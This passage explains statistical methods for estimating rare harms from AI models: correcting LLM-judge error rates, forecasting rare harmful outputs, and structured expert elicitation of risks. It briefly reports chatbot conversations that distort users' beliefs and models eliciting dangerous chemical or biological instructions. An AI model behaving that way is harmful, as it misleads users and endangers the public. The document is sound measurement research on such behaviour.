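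Large automated studies face the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues apply their rates for Claude to an assumed 100 million chatbot conversations a day and estimate that about 76,000 of them have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. That rate, 0.076%, corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations they studied, so the sampling error is only about 6%. But a false positive rate of 0.02% would account for about 20,000 of the 76,000. Sharma and colleagues also report separate figures for harm that had actually occurred, which they describe as a likely lower bound because some cases were missed. Those figures are a lower bound only if missed cases outnumber false flags.

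### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows r and f can work backwards from the measured rate. Rearranging q = rθ + f(1 − θ) gives q − f = θ(r − f), and so

θ = (q − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, the true prevalence.

The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in f can change the estimate greatly. If the analyst believes that f is 0.09% instead of 0.10%, the corrected rate is 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If the analyst believes that f is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. An error in sensitivity matters far less. For example, using 80% for r instead of 90% changes the corrected rate only from 0.010% to 0.011%.

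Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + θ̂² Var(r̂) + (1 − θ̂)² Var(f̂)] / (r̂ − f̂)².

At a prevalence of 0.01%, θ̂² is one hundred-millionth, so uncertainty about r almost disappears, while uncertainty about f counts in full.

Estimating f precisely takes a lot of labelling. By the rule of three, researchers need about 30,000 harmless items with no false flags to show that f is below 0.01%. People must first confirm that all of these items are harmless, which takes 500 hours at one minute each. Even then, f could be as high as the prevalence, in which case about half of the flags would be false.

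If f is 0.1%, the same 30,000 items will produce about 30 false flags, and the estimate of f will have a margin of about 0.036 percentage points, more than three times the prevalence. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 380,000 items, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from zero to twice the true rate. If those items were a random sample of traffic, the people checking them would also have found about 38 harmful responses. Counting these directly would give the rate to within about a third, so the automatic labels would have added almost nothing.

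Pinterest's staff normally track the uncorrected rate internally and apply the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. This works reasonably well while f is a modest part of the measured rate. In the example, f is 92% of it, and no affordable validation set would make the correction precise.

The corrected estimate can also be unreliable when r is close to f. The labeller then flags harmful and harmless items about equally often, and dividing by the small difference between r and f magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking this difference, known as Youden's J, before trusting a corrected estimate. A low J is a good reason to doubt the estimate, but when harm is rare, most of a labeller's flags can be wrong even if its J is high. The labeller in the example has a J of 0.899, far higher than any in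 Fiedler's main case study, and eleven of its twelve flags are wrong. For a rare harm, the ratio of f to θ is a better warning sign.

### Error rates borrowed from other data

The correction also fails when the error rates come from data unlike the data being measured. The labeller might have a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1% on the borderline items of an enriched validation set. Using the 1% figure in the example would give a prevalence of about −1%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by sampling their validation items with the same weights as the main sample and reweighting them the same way.

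A judge's error rates can also differ between models, so developers may get misleading results if they measure them on one model's answers and reuse them for the next model. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of them correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges in the study were much better at grading Qwen's answers. The table shows the results for one judge, Mistral Large.

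| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, a method described below | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting, and the resulting interval did not show the problem. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

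These were common events. When the harm is rare, a much smaller change in the judge can produce a false result. Suppose a new model has the same 0.01% harm rate as the old one, but its style leads the judge to flag 0.12% of harmless answers instead of 0.10%. An analyst who reuses the old error rates will conclude that the harm rate has more than tripled.

### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations.

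With q = 0, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −f / (r − f), which is zero or negative for any judge that is better than chance, so no choice of error rates for such a judge can recover the 23 defects. By the rule of three, catching none of 23 implies a sensitivity below about 13%, but this treats the misses as random, and they had a more specific cause.

The agent's developers used an LLM judge, but they had not connected its quality scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none. The judge also had no suitable category for many of these problems, and 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart ended up under "brand voice". The result therefore reflects what happens after a detection more than what language models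 can detect. Anyone measuring a system's sensitivity should test the output that people will count.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing cannot limit the true rate without independent human data. Human data on the gate's sensitivity alone would be enough to set a limit. If human review shows that the gate catches at least a share r of harmful items, and it flags none of n items, the upper limit on prevalence is about 3/(rn). With a sensitivity of 50% and 30,000 items, the limit is 0.02%. As sensitivity approaches zero, the limit rises until it is useless.

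The human count was also incomplete. A single analyst made it and recorded only problems that recurred. When two people independently reviewed 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

### Prediction-powered inference and constrained likelihood

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge without estimating r and f separately. Researchers have the judge label a large set of items, and people label a small random validation set that the judge also labels. The estimate is

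θ̂ = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate on the validation set).

The part in brackets is the judge's average error. A refinement called PPI++ lets the analyst decide how much to rely on the judge:

θ̂ = human rate + λ(judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the validation set).

Here λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

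In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people labelled 20 to 200 on average. The judges were right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Chen and colleagues also proved that, with large samples, ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

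*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method, constrained maximum likelihood. It finds the values of θ, r and f that make the observed human and automatic labels most probable, while keeping r and f within ranges that the human labels support. These limits add a little bias but make the estimates less variable. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

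These results provide little evidence about rare harms, because the same methods behave very differently at a rate of 0.01%. Chen and colleagues simulated prevalences from 10% to 90%, and Shen and colleagues used failure rates of 40% to 60% in their main simulations.

Suppose people label 200 random responses in the running example, where the judge's measured rate is 0.11%. The judge has an 82% chance of making no mistakes on these 200, in which case ordinary PPI subtracts nothing and returns 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If the judge makes one false flag, PPI subtracts half a percentage point and returns about −0.4%. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close to it. PPI++ does no better, because there is a 98% chance that none of the 200 responses is harmful, in which case the best λ appears to be zero and the estimate is zero.

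A larger validation set would make both methods work. A formula from Shen and colleagues then gives the most the judge can contribute under PPI++ or maximum likelihood without constraints. Compared with using the human labels alone, even unlimited automatic labels can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For a rare harm, this fraction is roughly the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. The table applies the formula to a judge with 90% sensitivity and a prevalence of 0.01%.

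| False positive rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real | Largest possible reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.019% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.001% | 0.010% | 90% | 81% |

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would be very good for most purposes, but here it reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 7%. The judge is useful only when its false positive rate is around or below the prevalence of the harm.

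Constraints on f could in principle overcome this limit if they came from outside knowledge, such as a large earlier validation study on comparable data, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the same human labels. If none of 100 harmless items were falsely flagged, their range for f would be about two percentage points wide, nearly 200 times the prevalence in the example. They also show that a wrong constraint on f does (1 − θ)/θ times as much damage as an equally wrong constraint on r, which is about 10,000 times as much at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

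Shen and colleagues tested their method at a prevalence of 1%, with a judge that was right 99% of the time. With 25 to 100 human labels, the average estimate was between 1.8% and 2.1%, about double the true rate. The typical error with 100 labels was nearly eight percentage points, so a few of the thousand runs must have been far off. At a prevalence of 2%, the estimates were much better with the same judge. With 100 labels, they averaged 2.1%, and the typical error was 1.2 points.

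### Checking the flags first

All of these comparisons assume that people label a random sample of items. For a rare harm, they can do better by labeling mainly the items the judge flagged, which amounts to using the judge's label as a risk score.

In the running example, the judge would flag about 1,090 of a million responses. People could check all of these in about 18 hours and would find the 90 that are harmful. If their labels are correct, at least 0.009% of the million responses are harmful, and the judge's false positive rate does not affect this lower bound.

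The ten harmful responses that the judge missed are much harder to find. If people also read 10,000 of the unflagged responses, they will probably find no harm, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.03% for the rate among unflagged responses. This puts the overall rate between 0.009% and about 0.039%. Reading 30,000 would lower the upper limit to about 0.019%. A useful upper limit therefore takes much more reading than a lower limit, which is a problem for a developer who needs the upper limit to show that a system is safe.

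Chen and colleagues outline how to extend their estimator to designs like this, in which some items are more likely than others to get a human label. The extended formula divides each human correction by the item's chance of getting a label, much as the Pinterest system does.

### Forecasting failures that no sample contains

The methods described so far record only whether each output was harmful. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that got a safe answer might get a harmful one on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance, called the elicitation probability, and uses it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

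Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. These are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. Jones and colleagues assume it will keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have about a one in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

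The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. To apply it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it.

Using only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to chance. If the riskiest of the 1,000 requests in the example had a probability of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about one in 310 instead of one in 60.

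Jones and colleagues' main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests, was too low 72% of the time.

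The gap between the two methods was wider in forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given probability, such as 50%, that hardly any in the sample exceeded. The new method was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the simpler one by a factor of 2,000 or more, so typical requests are evidently a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. This is fast and needs no rater, but it misses answers that give the same dangerous information in different words. In a smaller test, they generated 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

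Labelling errors would return if researchers used an LLM judge instead of a keyword. If the judge had a false positive rate of 0.1%, every harmless request would seem to have at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing harm. Researchers could not distinguish requests with a real chance of one in a million from those with no chance, and the forecast depends on these small differences.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many. In a related experiment on choosing models for automated attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they reached further ahead. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the sample, but attackers change their requests when they learn what works. OpenAI's simulations, which replay recent conversations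 with a new model, use a more realistic mix of requests, but they can count only the failures that appear during the replay.

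## Asking experts for probabilities when there are no events to count

A developer can forecast how often a model will give harmful answers by replaying conversations or extrapolating from the riskiest requests. But the harm people fear usually comes later, after someone acts on the answer and other safeguards fail. If those later events have never happened, or nobody has recorded them, the developer can ask experts how likely they are.

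Expert elicitation isn't always worth doing. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) discusses when it makes sense in health care. Experts may add little if good data already exist, or if they have seen so little themselves that they can't narrow down the likely range, as with the infection rate of a new virus. Elicitation is most useful between these extremes, when an important decision depends on the answer. Suppose a company would delay a model if it expected more than ten serious injuries per million users a year. If every expert's range lies below one, the company can go ahead with more confidence. If the ranges run from 0.1 to 1,000, it has mostly learned that it needs better data.

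An experiment would often be better than asking experts. Researchers can give some volunteers access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how well they do. But they can't run a realistic trial on a foreign intelligence service, or on a model that doesn't exist yet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) mention both obstacles in explaining why they relied on experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and several co-authors work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

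*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) also limits elicitation to questions of fact. Experts can estimate how many users will follow a piece of bad advice, but not whether a chatbot ought to remind grieving users that it is a machine. Averaging their answers to the second question would only hide a disagreement about values.

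### Turning a worry into a question

"The new model might make some people psychotic" is a reasonable worry, but experts can't give it a useful probability until someone makes it more specific.

| Part of the question | Vague version | Defined version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A user becomes psychotic because of the chatbot | A first hospital admission for psychosis in which at least two of three psychiatrists, after reading the records and chats, judge that the chatbot contributed |
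| Population | Users | Adults in France who use the model at least once a week |
| Period | Soon | The 12 months after release |
| Conditions | None | The model keeps the safeguards it had at release |
| Answer | How likely is it? | How many out of one million such users? |

The conditions matter because experts with the same opinion of the chatbot may disagree about how the company will respond. An expert who expects the company to fix the problem after the first bad headlines will give a lower probability than one who doesn't.

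The form of the answer matters because "How likely is it?" can refer to the risk for each user or the chance of at least one case among all users. If the rate is one per million users and the model has ten million users, each user's risk is one in a million, but the chance of at least one case is above 99.99%.

The defined event still depends on the judgement of three psychiatrists, so anyone who later checks the experts' estimates will face the same problems of labelling and disagreement.

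Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two specialists from outside the panel review the draft questions. Experts may still misunderstand a carefully worded question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to complete one step of an attack with a language model's help. They specified the kind of group and target, and told the experts to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded and that the group had full access to the model. They described the model's ability by the hardest task it could solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Seven of the twenty people they invited answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' responses after later discussions confirmed that these experts had misunderstood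 the question. The exclusion was reasonable because they had checked, whereas excluding responses just for being unusual might have removed a real disagreement.

### The IDEA protocol step by step

SaferAI's studies follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. Hemming and colleagues suggest a panel of about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, who begin by working alone. For a quantity or a rate, each expert answers four questions in this order:

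1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The best guess comes third so that experts think about reasons for high and low values before they give one. The word "plausible" discourages ranges that are too wide to be useful, such as 0 to 1 for a probability. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range.

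Suppose one expert answers the psychosis question with a lowest value of 2 per million, a highest value of 60 and a best guess of 10, and is 60% confident in the range. Another expert may be 90% confident in a different range, so the analyst rescales every range to the same level, often 80%, before the group compares them. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest value, C the expert's confidence and S the common level,

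new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C.

The expert's range becomes about −0.7 to 77 per million, and the analyst replaces the impossible lower limit with zero. Experts are asked to choose a confidence level before the conversion because, in an earlier study cited by Hemming and colleagues, experts were less overconfident when they had to choose the level themselves.

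The protocol leaves out the fourth question for a single event, such as whether a regulator will withdraw the model within a year. The expert's answer is already a probability, and most people would struggle to say how confident they are in it.

Next, the experts see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, and checks whether people have read the question differently. The experts don't have to agree. Each then gives a second estimate in private, so nobody has to defend their first answer in public or give in to a senior colleague. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately.

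Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, one expert gave a far higher number than the others, who all answered 0.5 or less, and the average was 10.16. Only three experts changed their estimates after the discussion, but the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14, so the average went from more than 70 times the true value to a little more than twice it.

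*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method with 76 people in eight groups, who answered 14 questions about the reef before the results were known. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess in the second round, 36 became more accurate. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. But when a group's average best guess changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. Some of the largest individual gains came from clearing up misunderstandings about what a question meant.

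These results support discussing the question before relying on the answers. They don't show how much people would have improved by thinking again without a discussion, because every group had one. The questions were about things like water temperature and fish catches, which experts had seen many times, so the results may not carry over to harms that nobody on the panel has seen.

### Delphi and SHELF

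In the Delphi method, experts also estimate alone and then revise, but they don't talk to each other. After each round they receive a summary of the group's answers, and the rounds continue until the experts agree enough. According to Soares and colleagues, researchers have no settled definition of how much agreement is enough, and have used anything from 51% to 80%. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids this by fixing the number of rounds and then combining the answers mathematically. Delphi works well for large or scattered panels and prevents a confident speaker from dominating. But experts who can't question each other may find it harder to notice that they are answering different questions, and some may move towards the group's average just because it is the average.

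In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, a group of experts tries to agree on a single probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. Each expert first works with a facilitator, for example by placing chips in boxes that stand for different ranges of values, with more chips for likelier ranges. The group then discusses the individual distributions. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from the discussion. Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF for subjects with little evidence, because experts can learn from one another. They also warn that aiming for consensus can make the final distribution too narrow, which is a serious drawback if its purpose is to show how much is still unknown. For a rare harm, boxes that each cover a factor of ten would be better than boxes that each cover ten percentage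 points, because all the chips would end up in the lowest ten-point box.

### When the probability is very small

Some answer formats prevent experts from stating a small probability. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to ask doctors about familiar groups, such as how many of 20 patients would have a certain outcome. This is a natural way to think about a common outcome, but a doctor who believes the rate is one in 10,000 has to answer either zero, which means the harm never happens, or one, which is 500 times too high. Whole percentages have the same problem, since the smallest answer above zero, 1%, is 100 times too high.

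If an expert gives zero for one step in a chain of events, the whole chain gets a probability of zero. If analysts then use that zero as their starting probability, no new evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule. An expert who answers zero may only mean "too small to bother with", so the facilitator should ask whether one in a million would be too high, and then one in a billion.

The analyst can also introduce a zero by accident, as in the earlier example. The expert gave 2 per million as the lowest plausible rate, but the rescaled range started at zero because IDEA's formula adds and subtracts. Expressed as multiples, the expert's lowest value is a fifth of the best guess and the highest is six times the best guess. Rescaling those multiples instead gives a range of about 1.2 to 109 per million. Hemming and colleagues use the simpler additive formula mainly to help experts compare ranges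 during the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any range that no longer reflects their views. Experts may need to do this often when the harm is rare.

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies wherever possible because they are less ambiguous than percentages. "A 0.1% risk" could refer to users, conversations or days, while "10 out of 10,000 users in a year" specifies the group and the period. Their guide doesn't compare how accurate the two formats are for very small probabilities.

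Frequencies also help prevent recording errors. Hemming and colleagues mention that experts sometimes enter a proportion where the form asks for a percentage. With a common event, an analyst will probably notice that an expert has entered 0.6 instead of 60. With a rare harm, 0.05 could mean 0.05% or 5%, and both may look reasonable.

When experts answer in the "1 in N" format, the combined estimate depends on whether the analyst averages the probabilities or the values of N. Suppose one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1 in 198, while averaging the values of N gives 1 in 5,050, which is about 26 times lower. A fixed denominator, such as "out of one million users", avoids this problem and makes it easier to see which of two risks is larger.

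Anchoring is harder to prevent. In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues told the experts that the criminal group had a 25% chance of completing the step without a language model. The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise this to 30–35%. The models may have been of little help, or the experts may have stayed near 25% because they had just read that number.

Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until after the first private estimates. This has a drawback for rare harms, because an expert who has never seen a base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Researchers could ask for one estimate before showing the base rate and another afterwards, and keep both.

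Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, found some evidence that experts don't just accept the numbers they are given. They sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities to review. They had falsified three of these, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. However, the test had only one reviewer, and looking for mistakes in someone else's numbers is different from producing your own.

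Experts can also anchor on their own earlier answers. An expert asked for the rate of harm with and without an AI system will probably base the second number on the first. Jiang and colleagues warn about this in clinical trials, where doctors estimate results with and without a treatment, and advise against treating the two answers as independent.

### Breaking the harm into steps

Few people have a feel for a probability like one in 100,000, but a specialist may have a good idea of how often attackers get past a particular defence. Analysts therefore often divide a harm into steps and multiply the probabilities. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is

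P(harm) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

As in the earlier phishing example, small differences in the probability of each step compound. Five steps at 0.5 each give an overall probability of about 3%, while five at 0.7 give about 17%.

The words "given A" in the formula are easy to forget. Suppose that half of the groups attempting an attack are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% for each of the five steps, and multiplying these averages gives a 3% chance of completing all five. The true chance is almost 30%, because nearly all the groups that get past the first step are skilled. An expert who took this into account would give 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the others.

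Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI can create the same kind of link, because a model that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others. Most current risk models assume the estimates are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. But modelling every link is difficult, because experts would have to supply another uncertain number, the strength of the link, for each pair of estimates. Five estimates form ten pairs, and ten form 45.

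Other mistakes in the breakdown can make a harm look rarer than it is. If there are ten independent routes to the harm, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, but a chain that covers only one route gives an estimate of 3%. Including a step that is useful to attackers but not essential also lowers the estimate, because the calculation counts everyone who fails at that step as having failed altogether.

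Murray and colleagues argue that narrow steps are easier to think about and show where a new defence would help most. But they also note that an expert asked a broader question, such as how often a certain kind of group gets into a company's systems, can draw on past results without listing every way in. With narrow steps, experts may imagine different methods, so the combined numbers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore divide a step only until an expert can estimate it, and usually leave it whole if data exist on how often it succeeds overall. This seems sensible, though they don't test whether more detailed models give more accurate answers. Researchers could also ask each expert for the total probability and discuss any large gap between that and the product of the step probabilities.

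### SaferAI's study of cyber risk

The 2025 study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues shows how much work this takes. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and consulted a panel of human experts on the effect of AI in one of them, using simulated experts for the rest. In each model,

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

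Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They split the probability of success into several steps, which brought the number of factors to ten. Each expert estimated every factor for five levels of AI ability, which made about 50 estimates. Each estimate needed a best guess, a lowest and a highest value, a level of confidence and a written reason, so each expert gave about 200 numbers in each of the two rounds. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation, but Murray and colleagues spread the work over a much longer period. They also tried to reduce the work by leaving out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Between the rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting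 events.

Murray and colleagues then fitted a curve to each answer and ran simulations to estimate the total damage. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the curve is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lower and upper limits of the fitted curve. If the limits are 1 and 1,000 and the best guess is 10, the mean is about 174. The expected damage can therefore depend mostly on the upper limit, which experts probably know least about.

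They also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A high correlation means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as certain when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. These experts weren't necessarily overconfident, because an expert who knows something the others don't should give a narrow range far from the average, and as Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group could be wrong.

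One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, the figure for attackers without it. Murray and colleagues suggest that the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have thought it was much too high. The estimate could then be sensible, even though comparing it with the official baseline would suggest that AI had cut the attackers' numbers or success by two thirds. Asking experts for their own baseline first would distinguish between these explanations, though their estimate for attackers with AI might then be anchored to that baseline.

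For one factor, another expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability. The expert may have been tired after so many questions, or may have judged that the benchmark has little to do with that part of an attack. Readers can't tell which from the numbers alone, so the written reasons are useful.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their baselines rely on patchy data, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't report successful attacks. No data directly link benchmark scores to real-world damage, so that link rests on the experts' judgement. Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, and they leave out most of the ways defenders might respond.

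If a type of attack has never happened, its baseline is zero, so experts can't describe AI's effect as a multiple of the baseline. They have to estimate an absolute number instead, with no history to guide them. Extreme losses are also hard to estimate, because the experts gave ranges around an average and had to allow for rare disasters in their heads. If 99 out of 100 attacks cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million.

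The study may still be useful for comparisons. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can produce very different figures for annual damage even when the same defence would reduce it most in both. Murray and colleagues also published their numbers so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree, which is much harder with a statement like "the risk is significant".

### Are there enough suitable experts?

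Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 specialists, who doubted that enough people could answer such questions well. Experts with deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity are already scarce. The participants thought meaningful estimates also require understanding how AI is developing, and that people with both kinds of knowledge are even rarer. Jackson and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread as more people see what AI systems do in practice. Some participants suggested using good general forecasters in the meantime, but others questioned whether these forecasters would know enough about highly technical subjects.

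According to Jackson and colleagues, experts struggle to make informed judgements without any earlier data, such as test results or reports of real incidents. Even with the right experts, elicitation therefore can't fully replace the missing evidence, and their estimates deserve the least trust for the harms with the least evidence.

The experts who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Jiang and colleagues warn that volunteers may have stronger opinions than their peers, and advise researchers to record why people decline. They also recommend choosing experts who aren't involved in the project. This could be difficult for AI, because many of the people who know a new model best work for the company that made it. In SaferAI's study, 34 of the 43 people approached did not take part. Their absence may not matter much if they were too busy, but if some stayed away because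 they thought nobody could answer the questions, the panel will have seemed more confident than the field as a whole.

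## Testing whether experts' probabilities can be trusted

An expert can know a subject well and still be bad at estimating probabilities. The only direct test is to compare the expert's probabilities with what happened. This takes many questions, because a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong unless the expert said 0 or 100%.

### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Informativeness is how much an expert's answers narrow down what to expect, either by giving different probabilities to different cases or narrow ranges for a quantity.

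Suppose 100 companies are each about to release a chatbot, and ten of them will have a serious incident within a year. Expert A gives every company a 10% chance. Expert B gives ten companies a 95% chance and the other 90 a 1% chance. Three of the ten companies that B rated at 95% have an incident, and so do seven of the other 90.

A is perfectly calibrated, but A's probabilities wouldn't help a regulator with time to inspect only ten companies decide which to choose. B gives a definite list, but only 30% of the incidents B considered nearly certain happened, and so did about 8% of those B had almost ruled out. The list is still somewhat useful, since companies on it had incidents about four times as often as the rest. A regulator who judged experts by calibration alone would prefer A, even though A can't tell one company from another, while judging them by informativeness alone would reward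 anyone who sounds certain.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number. The Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the expert's probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A's average is 0.090 and B's is 0.132. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how to split the average into three parts:

average Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

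Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened, so the expert can't change it. Resolution measures how well the expert separated likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration, which MacKay calls reliability, measures the gap between the expert's probabilities and the actual frequencies. B's score is 0.090 − 0.004 + 0.046 = 0.132. Knowing which companies were riskier lowered B's score by 0.004, but exaggerating the difference raised it by more than ten times as much. If B had said 30% and 8%, the score would have been 0.086, slightly better than A's.

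The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is −ln of the probability the expert gave to what happened. Both scores are "proper", meaning experts get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. But they treat small probabilities very differently.

| | Expert says 1 in 100 | Expert says 1 in 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |
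| Brier, event | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.009 |
| Logarithmic, event | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The Brier score barely separates the two experts, even when the event happens and one had thought it ten times less likely than the other did. By comparison, when an ordinary event happens, someone who gave it 70% scores 0.07 better than someone who gave it 60%. In a test that mixes both kinds of question, the ordinary question counts as much as about 700 rare ones where the event did not happen. With the logarithmic score, it counts as much as 17.

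MacKay explains the difference by comparing how the two scores penalize a small error. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the same whatever the true probability p. Under the logarithmic score, it is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 for an even chance and about 1,000 for a chance of one in 1,000. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to an expert who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

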